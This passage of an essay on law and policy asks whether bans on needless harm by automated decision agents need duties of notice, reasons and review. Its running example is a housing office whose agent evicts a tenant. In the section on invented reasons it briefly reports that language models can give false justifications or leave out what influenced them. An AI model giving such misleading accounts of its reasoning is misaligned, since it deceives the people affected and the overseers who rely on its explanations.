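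Anthropic has adopted a ban that protects the AI system. Since 12 November 2026, its rules have forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models, a change it announced on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Goa (2026) writes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that the company means extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Users may still swear in frustration, write dark fiction and test a model. Anthropic enforces the ban with a 2025 tool that lets a model end the conversation.

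Nobody knows whether a model can be harmed in a way that matters morally, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, rejects the idea. The ban is still defensible because it forbids only purposeless cruelty. Users lose very little by giving that up, so even a small chance that models have interests could justify it. The same reasoning is much stronger for the tenant, whose interests nobody doubts.

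### Why a correct procedure is not a justification

In 1994, the legal scholar Etienne Mureinik described South Africa's new constitution as a bridge from a culture of authority to a *culture of justification*, "in which every exercise of power is expected to be justified". *Justifying the culture of justification* stresses that he meant every exercise of power that affects people, including those that touch none of the classic liberties. He also meant that the justification must be substantive, so a government needs good enough reasons as well as a valid vote or a completed form.

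The German philosopher Rainer Forst provides a moral basis for this. In his view, people give reasons and expect them from others, so each person has a *right to justification*, meaning that nobody may subject her to rules they could not justify to her. It is unclear whether Forst would apply this right to every official act, since he also writes of a list of basic rights, which suggests a more limited role.

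The legal philosopher Dimitrios Kyritsis objects to the wider reading on the ground that a political order that reliably promotes justice might justify the laws made under it, so that nobody needs to justify each one separately. The housing office could then point out that a fairly elected legislature gave it power to withhold subsidies, and that might be all the justification the tenant can expect.

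*Justifying the culture of justification* replies by distinguishing wrong decisions from unreasonable ones. People who argue in good faith often disagree, and a vote is a fair way to choose between reasonable policies. Courts should leave that choice alone even if they would have chosen differently. But there is no reason to value a legislature's freedom to be unreasonable when it could as easily have been reasonable. Officials can reasonably disagree about whether to deduct €80 or €120 a month. Evicting a tenant to recover the same amount that instalments would have recovered is unreasonable, and the office loses nothing if a court rules that it is.

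This theory is about governments, so extending it to a lender or an employer requires a further argument, such as that a company can have as much power over someone's home or income as a government office has. The theory also supports the duties of notice, reasons and review in their own right. The philosopher Alon Harel argues that a person whose right the state limits is owed a hearing even if the limit is justified, because otherwise she has no say in a matter that is hers. A ban on needless harm therefore cannot replace the duties, or vice versa.

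### Four links between the duties and the bans

**Reasons can expose harm that has no justification.** If the office writes, "We stopped your subsidy because this recovers the full €1,200", the tenant can answer that instalments would recover it too. But most existing duties would let the office leave that sentence out. The GDPR and Colorado's law require an account of how the decision came about, and the office could satisfy them by saying that the agent found a debt and stopped the subsidy. Where the proportionality test applies, the state normally has to explain why a milder measure would not have worked, but often only once someone has sued. Most deployers do not currently have to name the purpose and the rejected alternatives in every letter about a serious loss, but requiring this would be a sensible extension of the law.

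**Under existing law, procedure cannot make banned harm lawful.** A provider that sells an app for undressing photographs breaches Article 5 even if it clearly labels the app as AI. Nothing in *Hope* suggests that a written notice and an appeal form would have made the hitching post acceptable. Consent lifts the ban on intimate images because it removes the wrong itself, which a well-run complaints process would not do.

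Human rights law offers a partial counterexample. In *A Culture of Justification or a Culture of Presumption*, Zysset describes how the European Court of Human Rights has increasingly examined the quality of a country's own procedure for adopting and applying a law, and has let this inform its view of the merits. A careful procedure can make the Court more willing to accept a harm. That is reasonable in a close case, such as when stopping the subsidy recovers an extra €1,000, because the judges may know less about local housing than the officials do. It would be a mistake where the harm achieves nothing, because there is then no difficult balance to leave to the officials.

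A ban on gratuitous harm applies before the act, while review usually comes after it. An office can program its agent so that it must calculate how much instalments would recover before stopping a subsidy. If the tenant has to appeal instead, she may win only after the eviction. The difference is smaller when a deployer ignores the ban, because courts and regulators generally enforce it only afterwards. Uber, for example, was fined years after the first suspensions.

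The AI Act also shows that a legislature can require review before a system is used. Police who want to identify people in public by live facial recognition normally need a judge or an independent authority to agree beforehand that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they may start first but must apply for permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. No comparable rule covers subsidies, but a housing office could adopt one by requiring a person to approve any step that might lead to someone losing their home.

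**A ban on gratuitous harm still applies while notice is lawfully delayed.** Investigators may have good reason not to tell a suspect what they are doing, but she then can't object to needless harm because she doesn't know who is causing it or why. Suppose the housing office may lawfully check in secret whether a tenant has undeclared income. It still may not cut off her subsidy merely to see whether she can manage without it.

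In some areas, the law keeps limits on harm at least as firm when notice is delayed or withheld. The AI Act lets member states delay certain notices in police work, but the prohibitions in Article 5 still apply. In 1978, the European Court of Human Rights held that states may use secret surveillance only as far as it is strictly necessary, so secrecy made the test stricter. No general rule of this kind covers private companies. The argument for one is that outsiders have less chance of stopping secret harm, so the limits on it should be at least as firm as those on open harm.

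### Invented reasons and disputed purposes

An office that has evicted a tenant for no reason can try to invent a justification afterwards. It might say that it stopped the subsidy to deter other tenants from ignoring their debts. A language model can write such a justification in seconds, and experiments have found that models can give reasons that are false or that omit what influenced the model.

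The purpose test is the easiest to defeat in this way, because it depends on what the deployer was trying to achieve. The test of milder means is harder to defeat, because a reviewer can compare what each method would have recovered without relying on anything the agent wrote. Offices can strengthen the purpose test by recording the purpose when they delegate the task. If the recorded purpose is "recover overpayments within a year", the reviewer can disregard deterrence as an afterthought. If the office had listed deterrence from the start, it would have to show that evictions make other tenants pay.

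That precaution does not settle who may choose the purpose or how broadly they may define it. The task has no milder alternative if it is defined as "recover €1,200 by stopping the subsidy", but "protect public money" could include almost any saving. A public body would naturally start with the statute, although legislators often write in general terms.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the question of whether someone is entitled to hold a power comes before the question of whether they use it fairly. They accept that many lenders and employers who automate decisions are using powers the law already makes legitimate. They are concerned about new power, which often arises when outside experts make policy choices while building a system. They cite COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk of releasing people before trial, which gave its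 private developer an influence over detention that had belonged to the state.

The housing office could have the same problem. If its supplier set the agent to prefer the fastest way to recover money, then the supplier chose the purpose that led to the eviction, and no legislature authorised it to. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent often makes such power legitimate, because people cannot see how the systems work and have little choice about using them. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. A council could vote to put keeping tenants housed ahead of recovering the money, and the office could require the supplier to build that priority into the agent.

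Companies are harder to constrain, because making a profit is a legitimate purpose and needless harm to a customer is sometimes slightly profitable. A debt collector that saves €5 by choosing the harsher method can argue that the milder one was not equally good. Only a proportionality test, which weighs the harm against the saving, would rule this out, and private law in most countries has no general test of this kind. Legislators therefore have to write specific rules, such as limits on how much of someone's wages a creditor may take.

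### Error, neglect and burdensome appeals

The best-known failures of automated systems did not begin with a plan to hurt anyone. Robodebt, for example, did much of its damage through a faulty method that officials kept using. If most harm arises this way, a ban on gratuitous harm may seem to address the wrong problem, and effort may be better spent on accurate data and working appeals.

The objection is right about the first mistake. If an office confuses two people with the same name in good faith, a review should correct the error. Treating every such error as a forbidden act would make the ban so broad that officials would stop taking it seriously. But an error can become gratuitous in two ways.

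One reason to call the harm gratuitous is that the welfare office could have avoided it at almost no cost. Its software already held both women's addresses when it attributed the warehouse wages to the food-assistance claimant. The office could have automated a question to her about the difference before stopping her payment, and asking would have been less harmful. Whether to require a more expensive check, such as phoning every employer, is a question of proportion, which the office can judge by weighing cost against harm as in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

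The other is that somebody learns of the error and lets it continue. US prison law makes a similar distinction. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a prison doctor's accidental failure to give adequate care is not a wanton infliction of pain, but that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs is. This distinction would also suit automated decisions, although no statute named here applies it to them. Once 50 claimants have proved that a matching rule is wrong, the office can hardly describe the next 500 stoppages as mistakes. Repeated complaints don't by themselves change how software runs, so the office would need to assign a named official to count them.

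Procedures can also cause needless harm themselves. Suppose an office makes 1,000 people prove their past income before it will reconsider a debt, and each spends five hours finding old payslips. That takes 5,000 hours, and some people will give up and pay money they don't owe. If staff could look up the same figures in tax records in three minutes per case, the work would take 50 hours.

The three tests apply to appeals as well as original decisions. Checking someone's income is a proper purpose, but demanding payslips fails the test of milder means if the office can lawfully get the figures itself. Asking a claimant whether she has ever worked at Northgate passes, because she can answer in a minute and her answer helps the reviewer check the likely mistake.
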